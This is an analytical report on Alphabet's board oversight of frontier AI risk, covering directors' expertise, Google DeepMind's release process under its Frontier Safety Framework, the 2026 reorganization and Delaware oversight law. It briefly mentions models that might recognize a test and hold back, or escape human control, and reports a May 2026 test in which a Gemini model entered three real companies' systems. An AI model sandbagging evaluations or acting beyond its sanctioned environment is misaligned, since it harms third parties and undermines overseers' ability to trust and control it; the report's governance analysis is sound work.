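Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the votes to replace the directors, so a committee that blocked an important Gemini release against their wishes might not last beyond the next annual meeting. The 2025 settlement gives the Risk and Compliance Committee some protection, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a seat on the committee. A body like Anthropic's trust, with its own right to choose some directors, would be better protected, but Alphabet could create one only if the founders agreed to give up some of their control.

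An ordinary committee could still be useful. If the founders removed directors who had just objected to a model, they would attract attention from investors, employees and regulators, so they might prefer to wait a few weeks for more tests. The committee would be strongest if Alphabet had to disclose the committee's objections, because the founders could replace directors over a confidential objection without anyone outside the company knowing why.

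## Whether the directors have the expertise to judge AI risk

A committee with the power to delay a Gemini release would need members who could judge when a delay was warranted. In its 2026 opposing statement, Alphabet's board claimed "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" and argued that this made changes to the charters unnecessary.

The board offered little evidence that its directors have expertise in AI specifically. It cited the "foundational and visionary perspective" of the two founders and the chief executive, none of whom is independent. It also cited directors who have led famous universities and other organizations, but leading a university doesn't teach someone how language models fail. The proxy statement groups directors' skills into technology and innovation, finance, global business, nonprofit boards, and leadership. The technology category is broad enough to include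 both a machine learning researcher and an investor who spent years at internet companies.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Technical depth" could mean several things, and a director can have one kind without the others. Suppose managers report that a new Gemini model tried to break into a test network and failed. Directors with different backgrounds would ask different questions:

- **Computing in general.** Did the test network have the same defences as a real company's?
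- **Machine learning**, the method of building systems that learn from data, as Gemini does. Would the model succeed with more attempts, better tools or a little more training?
- **The safety of advanced AI.** Did the testers try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and could it have recognized the test and held back?
- **The management of risk in large institutions.** Who checked the result, what happens if it's wrong, and who can stop the launch?

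The board's claim is easiest to defend for computing. The table summarizes what the directors' biographies in the proxy statement show about three of the four areas. It leaves out the safety of advanced AI because none of the ten biographies lists any work on it.

| Director | Computing | Machine learning | Risk in large institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy | Professor of computer science; Turing Award | None listed | President of Stanford for 16 years |
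| Arnold | None listed | Her laboratory designs enzymes with AI | Runs a university research group |
| Chávez | Computer science degree; former chief information officer of Goldman Sachs | None listed | Former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs |
| Ferguson | None listed | None listed | Former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve; former chief executive of the financial company TIAA |
| Washington | Finance posts at software companies; oversaw IT at the drug maker Gilead | None listed | Former finance chief of Gilead |
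| Doerr | Two degrees in electrical engineering | None listed | Chairs a venture capital firm |
| Shriram | Former president of a database company | None listed | Former executive at Amazon |
| Page | Computer science degree; co-founded Google | None listed | Former chief executive of Alphabet |
| Brin | Computer science degree; co-founded Google | None listed | Former president of Alphabet |
| Pichai | Led the development of Google products, including Chrome and Android | Shifted Google's strategy to AI | Chief executive of Alphabet |

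Some of these directors surely know more about AI than their short biographies suggest. But the board wrote the biographies for the same document in which it claimed unmatched expertise, so it had a strong reason to mention relevant experience.

### The independent directors

Hennessy has the strongest technical record of the seven. He made his name in processor design and won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He also co-founded MIPS Technologies and Atheros Communications, according to The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*. This background makes him well placed to question a plan for new chips or data centres, but judging whether a model is safe is a different skill, which even an excellent chip designer may never have studied.

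However, he and eight others wrote a paper on AI's effects on jobs, schools, medicine and other fields, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). It explains how neural networks learn and why they improved so quickly after 2012, so he has at least a working knowledge of the subject. One of his co-authors was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The board's chair could therefore consult someone well informed about AI, though Dean's own work was part of what the board oversees.

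Arnold won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and is the only independent director whose biography mentions using AI in her own work. She probably knows from experience that a model's confident answer can fail in the laboratory. She might also be useful if a Gemini model began giving dangerous help with biology, since she could judge whether its advice would work. But using AI to design enzymes is different from testing a general-purpose model for deception or hacking.

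Chávez comes closest to combining the different kinds of knowledge. He has a master's in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. He co-founded a software company and later held senior technology and finance jobs at Goldman Sachs, so he is used to asking both how a system works and how much a failure would cost.

Ferguson and Washington have experience in large institutions. Ferguson served at the Federal Reserve and was an executive at the reinsurer Swiss Re, whose business is largely pricing the risk of unlikely disasters. Washington began her career in accounting and has been a senior auditor at Deloitte. Doerr and Shriram have spent decades investing in technology companies. Investing experience is useful for judging whether a product will sell, but not necessarily for recognizing a flawed safety test.

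### Knowledge and committee seats

The Risk and Compliance Committee, which helps oversee AI risk, has an economist (Ferguson), a finance executive (Washington) and a technologist from banking (Chávez). The directors with the most scientific training, Hennessy and Arnold, sit on the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee instead.

Chávez is therefore the only one of the committee's three members with a computing degree. Ferguson, an economist, chairs the committee. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the chair draws up the agenda in consultation with members and managers, so Ferguson has much of the say over whether the committee discusses a particular safety test.

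The board could reasonably reply that overseeing risk is a skill of its own. Many failures of oversight aren't technical, and a director doesn't need to understand neural networks to notice that testers ran out of time, that nobody checked their work, or that the person who approved a launch will get a bonus for it. Ferguson, a former central banker, and Washington, a former auditor, have more practice at this than most computer scientists. If three AI researchers joined the committee, it could easily discuss the model at length and ask too few questions about who was responsible for it.

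Experience in finance is less useful for judging AI risk because it depends partly on conditions that AI lacks. Banks have decades of data on defaults, and regulators largely agree on what to measure. AI developers have only a few years' experience with frontier models, and a test that was adequate for last year's model may be too easy for this year's. A director with a financial background would know to ask whether a model had passed its tests, but it takes someone who knows AI to ask whether the tests are still adequate.

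Hennessy and Arnold can sit in on the committee's meetings, which would solve part of the problem. But Alphabet doesn't disclose whether they do, and they would have to know in advance that a meeting was worth attending. Making one of them a member would be simpler.

Alphabet is more exacting about directors' financial knowledge than about their knowledge of AI. Its proxy statement names Ferguson as the Audit Committee's financial expert under SEC rules, and the board has determined that all three committee members can read basic financial statements, as Nasdaq requires. The same three people make up the Risk and Compliance Committee, but the proxy statement reports only that they are independent in that role. The board could set a similar requirement for AI by having at least one member who can read a model's safety evaluation and question the people who ran it. This would be a modest standard,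 and the board might already be able to meet it.

Adding AI to the Audit Committee's charter, as the 2026 proposal on AI oversight sought to do, would not have made the committee's members experts in it. The sponsors argued that the change would give the board "specialized expertise", but it would have assigned the subject to the same three directors, Ferguson, Chávez and Washington.

### How far "unmatched" holds up

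The board also claimed "unmatched expertise in technology and risk management". Its members include two of Google's founders, a Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate, which few companies could match, so the claim is plausible for computing and science in general.

Relying on directors without specialist expertise is harder to defend for AI than for other risks. When OpenAI reorganized its Safety and Security Committee as an independent body in September 2024, it made Zico Kolter, the head of a university machine learning department, its chair. None of Alphabet's independent directors has a comparable background, and the closest, Arnold, doesn't sit on the risk committee. OpenAI, a direct competitor, has therefore chosen someone whose expertise fits the job more closely than Alphabet has, though one appointment doesn't make its board better overall.

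A comparison with Anthropic is more favorable to Alphabet. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors and advises its leaders on major decisions about AI risk. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* named three trustees in October 2026: the physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. None of these descriptions mentions machine learning. Anthropic evidently also considers central banking and general scientific judgment useful for overseeing AI, although the trust is not a board committee and may rely on specialists elsewhere.

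The directors who know Alphabet's technology best are probably those who are not independent. Pichai runs the company. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reported that they still take part in Google's AI work. This closeness helps these directors understand what a model can do, but they may also be reviewing plans they helped make, and their fortunes depend on Gemini's success. The board counts their expertise in full when it claims to be qualified, but that expertise should probably count for less when the board's job is to check managers.

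Even a board of AI experts would need some way to make sure that somebody looked at the tests. The directors' knowledge is a reason to trust their judgment of the information they see, but it doesn't affect whether a charter should require managers to show them that information.

### What directors have said in public

Directors rarely explain their views on AI risk publicly. Under Alphabet's guidelines, management speaks for the company, and directors should coordinate with managers before talking to outside groups. The directors' silence is therefore weak evidence of what they think or know.

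Chávez has been the most direct. At a Reuters event in London on 30 June 2026, he criticized the US government for regulating each AI model's release separately and disclosing little about who makes the decisions or how. That month, Anthropic had disabled its most advanced models after the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Chávez said the right regulation "always happens after the fact", according to the Reuters story, which CNA published as *US approach to regulation of AI is problematic, Sixth Street's Chavez says*.

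Chávez wanted something like the annual stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, in which a bank estimates how much it would lose in a severe downturn and shows whether it could survive. An AI version might give every developer the same scenario, such as criminals using its best model to attack hospitals, and compare how well the developers' safeguards held up. He had evidently thought about how to test an industry before a disaster, which is encouraging in a member of the risk committee. His remarks are weaker evidence that he could judge the test of a particular model.

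Chávez's complaint about Washington also fits Alphabet. Outsiders can't see how the company decides to release a Gemini model, or whether any independent director takes part. Chávez was speaking as vice chairman of the investment firm Sixth Street, not for Alphabet, but he could raise the same objection at an Alphabet board meeting.

Hennessy's views are clearest in the 2024 paper he wrote with Cuéllar and others. They rejected both a hands-off approach and government overregulation, and thought the truth lay between "accelerationists" and "doomers". In high-stakes fields they wanted rigorous trials before wide use, and they considered it equally urgent to monitor systems after release. They noted that a technology's harmful side effects are often hard to predict until it is widely used, with social networking as their main example. A board chair who took that seriously would want regular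 reports on Gemini before and after its launch.

The paper is less helpful on the most severe risks. It mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform a wide range of tasks about as well as people) only to say that progress toward it could increase both benefits and dangers. It also gives programming tools as an example of a lower-risk use that the market can help to assess. That example is less convincing now, because a model that writes excellent code may also be good at finding weaknesses in other people's code. Hennessy was one of nine people who signed the paper, so some sentences may not reflect his own view, and he may have changed his mind since.

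Pichai speaks about AI far more often. In November 2025 he warned that no company would be immune if an AI investment bubble burst, as the BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'* reported, and he expected AI to disrupt society. In October 2026 Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, asked him about Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. He said Google had taken "a bit longer than our other models, given its capabilities" and had tested it for safety. This suggests that the chief executive considers risk when he sets a schedule, but the independent directors are supposed to check his judgment.

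### Training and outside help

Alphabet gives new directors written materials and presentations and arranges meetings with senior managers. It also encourages directors to continue their education and pays for it. But the 2026 proxy statement describes these programs as a way to keep up with "best practices and developments in corporate governance", and neither it nor the guidelines mentions AI in describing them. Directors may well get technical briefings that Alphabet doesn't count as education. Shareholders can't tell whether Ferguson or Washington has studied how Google tests its models.

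The Governance Committee is responsible for developing these programs, so Hennessy and Arnold could arrange a course on AI safety for the other directors. They also oversee the board's yearly self-assessment, in which directors comment on the full board, its committees and one another. They could easily add a question about whether each director feels able to challenge a safety evaluation.

The directors can also learn from managers. The guidelines encourage executives to bring people directly involved in a subject to board meetings, and Alphabet employs some of the world's leading AI researchers. Demis Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, could explain a model's dangers to the directors better than almost anyone, but he has also spent years building these systems, so independent experts would be a better check. Alphabet doesn't disclose whether the directors have ever hired any to advise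 them on AI.

The longer-term remedy is to recruit a director who has worked on AI safety. The guidelines set a minimum of five directors but no maximum, and the board fixes the number by resolution, so no current director would have to leave. The Governance Committee can use a search firm, and its criteria already include "specific areas of expertise". Suitable candidates are scarce, and many have worked for Google or its competitors, which could raise questions about their independence. The other directors might also defer to a single specialist on everything technical. But the committee would have at least one member who could tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one.

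## Whether the board reviews decisions about frontier models

A forum inside Google DeepMind approves new Gemini models, and Google's published release rules give Alphabet's directors no stated role in the decision. Some directors sit on an AI council, but it advises on long-term questions and doesn't approve models. Executives may still tell directors about important test results, but no public document appears to show that they did so for any particular model before its release.

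### From training to release

Google DeepMind tests its most capable models under the Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, a web page, lists four versions, from the first in May 2024 to version 3.1 of 17 April 2026. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
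- help with cyberattacks;
- manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale; and
- models that greatly speed up AI research or could escape human control.

For each kind, the laboratory defines at least one critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model then goes through roughly these steps:

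1. Before the first release outside Google, evaluators test how close the model is to each level. They give it extra tools and computing power, since outside users may do the same. Later versions need a full assessment only if they have gained abilities that could undermine the earlier safety judgment.
2. If the results reach an "alert threshold", which should give warning before the model reaches a critical level, the laboratory studies the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually add safeguards, but it may just reset the threshold if the model is still far from the critical level.
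3. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or checking who its users are. Testers then try to get around them. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to release.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can't release the model until it does.
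5. After release, the laboratory watches for misuse and sends important changes to the safety case back to the same governance function.

The fourth step depends on judgment as well as measurement, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Reviewers can consider how many people will get the model and whether a competitor has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. If a competitor has, Google's release would add little risk, which counts in favor of releasing the model. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer followed it, each could release a dangerous model because another already had. Whether Google should rely on this argument is partly a question of ethics and reputation, so directors are probably better placed to decide that than to interpret a test score.

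The Framework has no approval step for starting a training run. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level if it judges the security around the model adequate. The rules on misuse require approval only for release outside Google. Models that could speed up AI research or escape control also need approval before "high-risk" use inside the company. The most advanced level describes a model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. The decision to use such a model internally might be the most important Google ever made about AI, and it could come months before a release. The Framework would presumably leave that decision to the same governance function.

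Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its yearly account of responsible AI, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so the forum is probably all or part of the governance function in the Framework. Google does not name the forum's members. Another internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that predates the 2026 reorganization, names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as the council's chairs.

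| Decision | Who makes it | Stated role for Alphabet's board |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Not stated | None, though the board oversees investment in AI infrastructure |
| Judging test results against the thresholds | Google DeepMind, with outside experts as needed | None |
| Reviewing research and projects | Responsibility and Safety Council | None |
| Releasing a model | Launch Review forum | None |
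| Releasing a product that uses the model | Other launch forums and expert reviewers | None |
| Warning others of a serious danger | Google DeepMind, which aims to inform governments | None |
| Reviewing updates to the Framework | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Possible |
| Advising on the long-term effects of advanced AI | AGI Futures Council | Some directors are members, and the board receives its advice |

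Under the Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that safeguards haven't dealt with. Surprisingly, it makes no similar commitment to tell Alphabet's directors, although executives would almost certainly tell the board before contacting a government.

Version 3.1 also added a section on governance, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 lacked. The new section is three sentences long and refers to responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and to "escalation procedures", which may or may not involve the board. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, welcomed the update overall but called this section "thin". When it published version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened the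 critical levels to identify threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance". Such governance would naturally include the directors, but Google DeepMind hasn't confirmed that it does.

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, is the best-documented example. Google credits the safety work to its safety and security teams, outside evaluators and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access. Google published a report on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", but its summary of the case doesn't identify who "we" were. Model cards, the short documents that accompany each model, are little help here because they are meant to explain how Google made a model and what it is for.

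The Risk and Compliance Committee was formed less than six weeks before Gemini 3 came out and met only once in 2025, so it could have discussed the model's test results at no more than one meeting before the launch. The full Board had more opportunities to discuss them.

### The council that includes directors

The AGI Futures Council consists of members of Google's senior management and of Alphabet's board, according to Google. It makes recommendations to the board and management about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its topics include priorities for technical safety and security, sharing AI's benefits widely, and national and international standards.

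This probably explains a puzzling line in the 2026 proxy statement, where the board wrote that Google manages AI risks under internal committees that include members of the board. The two descriptions of the membership are nearly identical. If they refer to the same council, the line means that some directors discuss where AI is heading, not that they review each model alongside managers.

The council is the best public evidence that questions about advanced AI safety reach the directors at all. Its value as a check depends on which directors belong to it, and Google hasn't disclosed their names. An independent director such as Hennessy could learn a good deal there about what worries Google's researchers, then ask about it when a new model was nearly ready. If its only directors are Pichai and the founders, the council adds no independent oversight.

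### The 2026 reorganization

The people in this chain changed in 2026. On 5 August, Demis Hassabis handed what he called his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" at Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). A Google spokesperson said Hassabis would work on research and strategy on AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports (Reuters, *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*).

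The three engineers who had jointly led Gemini's development also left. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left together in August. Any director who had relied on informal conversations with them would have needed new sources.

Hassabis might be more useful to the directors in his new position. He no longer has to get models out on time, so he has less reason to play down a danger. His work on the effects of AGI also overlaps with that of the AGI Futures Council. But he now knows less about daily decisions and can't order anyone to delay a launch. Google hasn't disclosed whether he reports to Alphabet's directors.

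In early September Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind into its global affairs organization, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, runs that organization, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

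These concerns are reasonable, because reviewers who work apart from the engineers may hear about problems later, and a department that argues against strict regulation may not welcome a finding that a Gemini model is dangerous. Still, separating reviewers from developers, as Schuett recommends, has advantages, since the team now answers to someone who isn't responsible for releasing Gemini.

The move also seems to have given the team a shorter route to the directors. Before, a warning from the team would normally have gone through Google DeepMind's management and then Pichai. Now it can go to Walker, who is responsible for at least some of the reviewers and meets the Risk and Compliance Committee in private "as appropriate". Alphabet has not disclosed any line to the committee for the executive who runs Gemini development.

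This could help the committee or make it too dependent on Walker, who oversees legal affairs, compliance, lobbying and now this team. If he thought a warning was exaggerated, the three directors might never hear it unless someone used the right to contact the committee directly. It's also unclear how many of the 90 people tested models before release and how many worked on policy or research.

### The February 2025 revision of the AI Principles

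Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance tools in February 2025. Its revised AI Principles emphasized bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress (Google, 2025). A year later, Google said it had updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. Google did not mention a decision by the directors in either explanation.

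The directors probably knew about the change. The board says that the managers who briefed it on AI in 2024 worked on the Principles every day, and it would be odd if they had discussed the Principles with the board regularly and then removed the best-known promises without telling it. But no public evidence suggests that the directors had to agree to the change.

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee approves changes to the Code of Conduct, so its three members would have to consider a new rule on gifts or conflicts of interest. No charter gives a committee the same power over the AI Principles, although a change to them could affect which military contracts Google accepts and which models it builds. The committee didn't exist in February 2025, so this difference doesn't explain what happened then.

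### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and restricted access to it at first. This fits what the Framework recommends, since a small release usually creates less risk than a large one. The governance function can allow a low-risk release to a few trusted testers before the full capability assessment.

Google may have restricted Argon because of a test result, as a general precaution, or for an ordinary reason such as a shortage of computing capacity. Pichai said the model took longer because of its capabilities, so safety is probably part of the explanation. He is also a director, so at least one board member knew about the schedule, but the other directors are supposed to check his decisions.

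The independent directors very probably discussed when Google's next big model would come out. Observers had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, and it still hadn't appeared in August. Reuters reported that investors feared Google was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the reorganization. A board that ignored this would neglect its oversight of strategy. But a discussion of the delay could easily have been about competitors and lost sales. It would count as a review of risk only if the directors also learned what the safety tests had found and why the managers thought a restricted release was safe enough.

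### The May 2026 test

In May 2026 Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise on a Gemini model. The model was supposed to work against a fictional company in a closed environment, but Irregular had left internet access on by mistake, and the model entered the systems of three real companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the model stopped after identifying the companies as real.

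Irregular told the affected laboratories about the incidents in late July. Google contacted the three companies and notified federal authorities, but it did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google didn't think it had to disclose them, because the model had done no harm and had stopped by itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google also said the model was not its newest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) noted.

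No news report appears to address whether anyone told Alphabet's directors. The only executive widely quoted was Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. Between late July and September, Google evidently decided to inform the authorities but not the public, and it hasn't disclosed who made either decision.

Google had enough time to brief the board, since about seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and Google's public confirmation. The full board met eight times in 2025, or about every six and a half weeks. At that rate, it probably had at least one regular meeting in that period. Directors who followed the news could also have asked whether Google used the same testing firm as its competitors.

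Google's reasons for not disclosing the incidents publicly are weaker as reasons for not telling its directors. A model that stops itself may be less alarming than one that doesn't, but Google still had to deal with unauthorized access to three companies, a contractor's mistake and a notice to the federal government. Those are legal and reputational matters, which the Risk and Compliance Committee oversees. The committee's charter refers to "principal" risks, however, and managers could have judged the incidents too small to qualify, in which case the committee may have learned of them from the newspaper.

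### Decisions that require directors

Outsiders can't see most board discussions about money either, but the rules for financial decisions are much clearer. The table compares some financial decisions with decisions about AI.

| Matter | What directors do |
|---|---|
| Issuing new shares | The board must authorize it under Delaware law |
| Buying services from the outside auditor | The Audit Committee approves all of them in advance |
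| Deals with insiders | The Audit Committee reviews and approves them |
| Changes to the Code of Conduct | The Risk and Compliance Committee reviews and approves them |
| Acquisitions | The full Board oversees the risks |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | The full Board oversees long-term investments |
| Changes to the AI Principles | No stated role |
| Release of a frontier model | No stated role |

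In his 2026 letter, Hennessy told shareholders that the board was committed to overseeing long-term investments, including those in AI infrastructure and energy, "with discipline and rigor". This is a general assurance, like those the board gives about AI risk, and it doesn't show that directors approved a particular budget. The June 2026 share offering to pay for AI infrastructure is better evidence, because Alphabet needed the board's authorization to issue the shares.

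The directors therefore have real but indirect influence over training, because Google can't train a larger model without the data centres to do it. A director who votes to raise the money decides roughly how much computing power Google will have, but not what it will train or how safe the result must be. No published rule requires the directors to act before Google releases a model, although they had to act before Alphabet could raise money for the computing equipment.

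Some of this difference is justified. Share issues are rare and easy to define, while Google DeepMind updates its models often and most updates are harmless. It would make little sense for ten part-time directors to approve every new version of Gemini. Laws and stock exchange rules also require directors to deal with auditors and insiders.

Alphabet's directors could still handle a few important decisions about frontier models. They can act without a meeting if they all agree in writing. According to Alphabet, the compensation committee did so 18 times in 2025, the Audit Committee eight times, the full board once, and the new Risk and Compliance Committee never. Models would reach a critical capability level much less often than the company makes pay awards, so the board's meeting schedule is no reason to leave directors out. A written vote alone would be a poor review, however, because directors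 would need time to read the safety case and question the people behind it.

### Drawing conclusions from missing evidence

What can be inferred from Alphabet's silence depends on the role directors might have played. They could approve releases, hear about test results beforehand, or learn about problems later. If they did approve releases, Alphabet would have had a strong reason to say so, because shareholders had complained that AI oversight was unclear and board approval of every frontier model would have been an excellent reply. Google also described its launch process in some detail and named the forum that approves models, but it mentioned directors in that passage only as members of the AGI Futures Council.

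The public record is fairly good evidence that directors don't routinely approve models, but very weak evidence about whether they get private briefings, because companies seldom disclose briefings and Alphabet expects directors to keep deliberations confidential. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an outsider starts with a 50% belief that directors approve releases, and thinks there is an 80% chance that Alphabet would disclose this if it were true. Finding no disclosure should lower that belief to about 17%. If the chance that Alphabet would disclose private briefings is only 10%, the same lack of disclosure should lower a 50% belief that they happen to just 47%.

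Exceptional cases are the hardest to judge. Google DeepMind's "escalation procedures" might require a report to the board when a model reaches a critical level. Google could reasonably keep the details private, and it may never have needed to use the procedures. The May test is somewhat more informative because it was a real incident with legal consequences. But Google had little reason to tell reporters about a board briefing, since that could have raised the question of why the directors had agreed to keep the incidents quiet.

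The board may oversee AI risk effectively, as it claims, but outsiders can't check this for frontier models. Alphabet's public documents would look the same whether all of the directors or none of them had read the Gemini 3 safety report before the launch.

### Records that would settle the question

Several kinds of internal records could provide an answer, especially if someone compared their dates with the dates of releases and incidents:

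- **Minutes and written consents** of the full Board and the Risk and Compliance Committee would show whether the directors discussed a model and made any decision about it. The most useful would be those from October and November 2025, when Google was preparing Gemini 3, and from late July to the end of September 2026.
- **Briefing papers** would show what the directors received. Minutes are often brief, and a line such as "management provided an update on AI" could describe a full safety report or a sales presentation.
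- **Launch Review records** would identify who approved Gemini 3 and Argon, what objections they heard and whether they referred anything to the board.
- **The escalation procedures** would show whether any test result or incident must go to directors, and how quickly.
- **The AGI Futures Council's membership list and recommendations** would show whether any independent directors take part and what the board does with the advice.

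Testimony could fill the gaps. Pichai, Kavukcuoglu and Walker should know what they told the directors, and Ferguson, who chairs the Risk and Compliance Committee, should know what he asked. All four may misremember and have reputations to protect, so their accounts would be most convincing if the papers supported them. The May test would be a good place to start because the question is narrow: on what date, if any, did someone at Google first tell an independent director that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems?

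## What the law and signed commitments require of the board

No law requires Alphabet's directors to approve Gemini models or to put AI in a committee's charter. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties, and it requires little more than an honest effort at oversight. Google made more specific commitments by signing two voluntary documents, a European code of practice and the White House accord of September 2026. Under the accord, an independent committee of the board should receive auditors' reports on AI controls, a step the board had considered unnecessary in the spring.

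### The duty of oversight

Directors' duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about kickbacks. Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to stop the practice. Chancellor William Allen thought the shareholders had a weak case and approved a modest settlement. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing legal problems to their attention, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

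Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so they don't learn of problems that need their attention. Courts also apply this to directors who see serious warnings, or "red flags", and knowingly do nothing.

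Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, even though that system failed to catch the problem.

Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had seen reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report bad results. The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed government inspection rules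 and that managers had kept the board informed about general operations.

The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It considered food safety "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it at board level. Directors can leave most risks to managers, but if they make no effort to learn about the risk most likely to destroy the company, it's hard to believe they tried to oversee it.

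Two later Court of Chancery decisions are relevant to Alphabet. In 2021 the court allowed a suit to proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, but no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the court counted this against the directors. In 2022 the court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' systems. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed it in the two years before the attack. The court thought this was poor oversight but saw no bad faith, and the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law.

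Most such suits fail early because of a procedural rule. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors, which at Alphabet would mean five of the ten, couldn't consider the request impartially. Shareholders usually need internal records to show this, and the Blue Bell plaintiffs relied on minutes they had obtained before suing.

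### The test applied to AI at Alphabet

If a Gemini model helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack that cost Alphabet billions of dollars in damages and lost business, shareholders suing the directors would cite the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. The board says AI affects almost every part of the company, so a judge could easily treat the safety of Alphabet's main models as mission critical. No committee charter names AI, the Risk and Compliance Committee helps with it "as needed", and no published rule requires managers to tell directors about a failed safety test. If the minutes covered AI strategy at length but never safety, Alphabet's directors would be in much the same position as Boeing's.

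The directors would answer that the law requires them to make an effort but doesn't prescribe a structure. They could show that the full Board discusses AI, that three directors can investigate any matter, and that managers test models under a written framework with help from outside evaluators. Courts treat a missing committee as evidence of neglect, but they don't require one. Even a few safety briefings a year would probably defeat a claim that Alphabet had no reporting system.

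Alphabet's directors could also argue that Blue Bell's problem was contaminated food, which the law clearly prohibits, while a model can do a lot of harm without Google breaking any law. Delaware judges have been much more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks. This defence is weakening as governments write rules for frontier models.

The directors have the stronger case on the public evidence. A claim that they had no system for overseeing AI risk would very probably fail unless the minutes contradicted what the board has told shareholders. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on the facts of a particular incident. The May 2026 test, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems, could be such a warning if directors heard about it and did nothing. But the incident seems to have cost Alphabet little, and shareholders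 need a loss to sue over.

Executives could be liable too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that officers owe a similar duty within their areas of responsibility. If Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, deliberately kept a serious warning from the board, shareholders could sue him even if the directors knew nothing about it.

Because the legal standard punishes only bad faith, the directors could meet it and still oversee AI badly. The board's compliance with the law therefore wouldn't show whether shareholders were right to want more.

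### The lawsuit over training data

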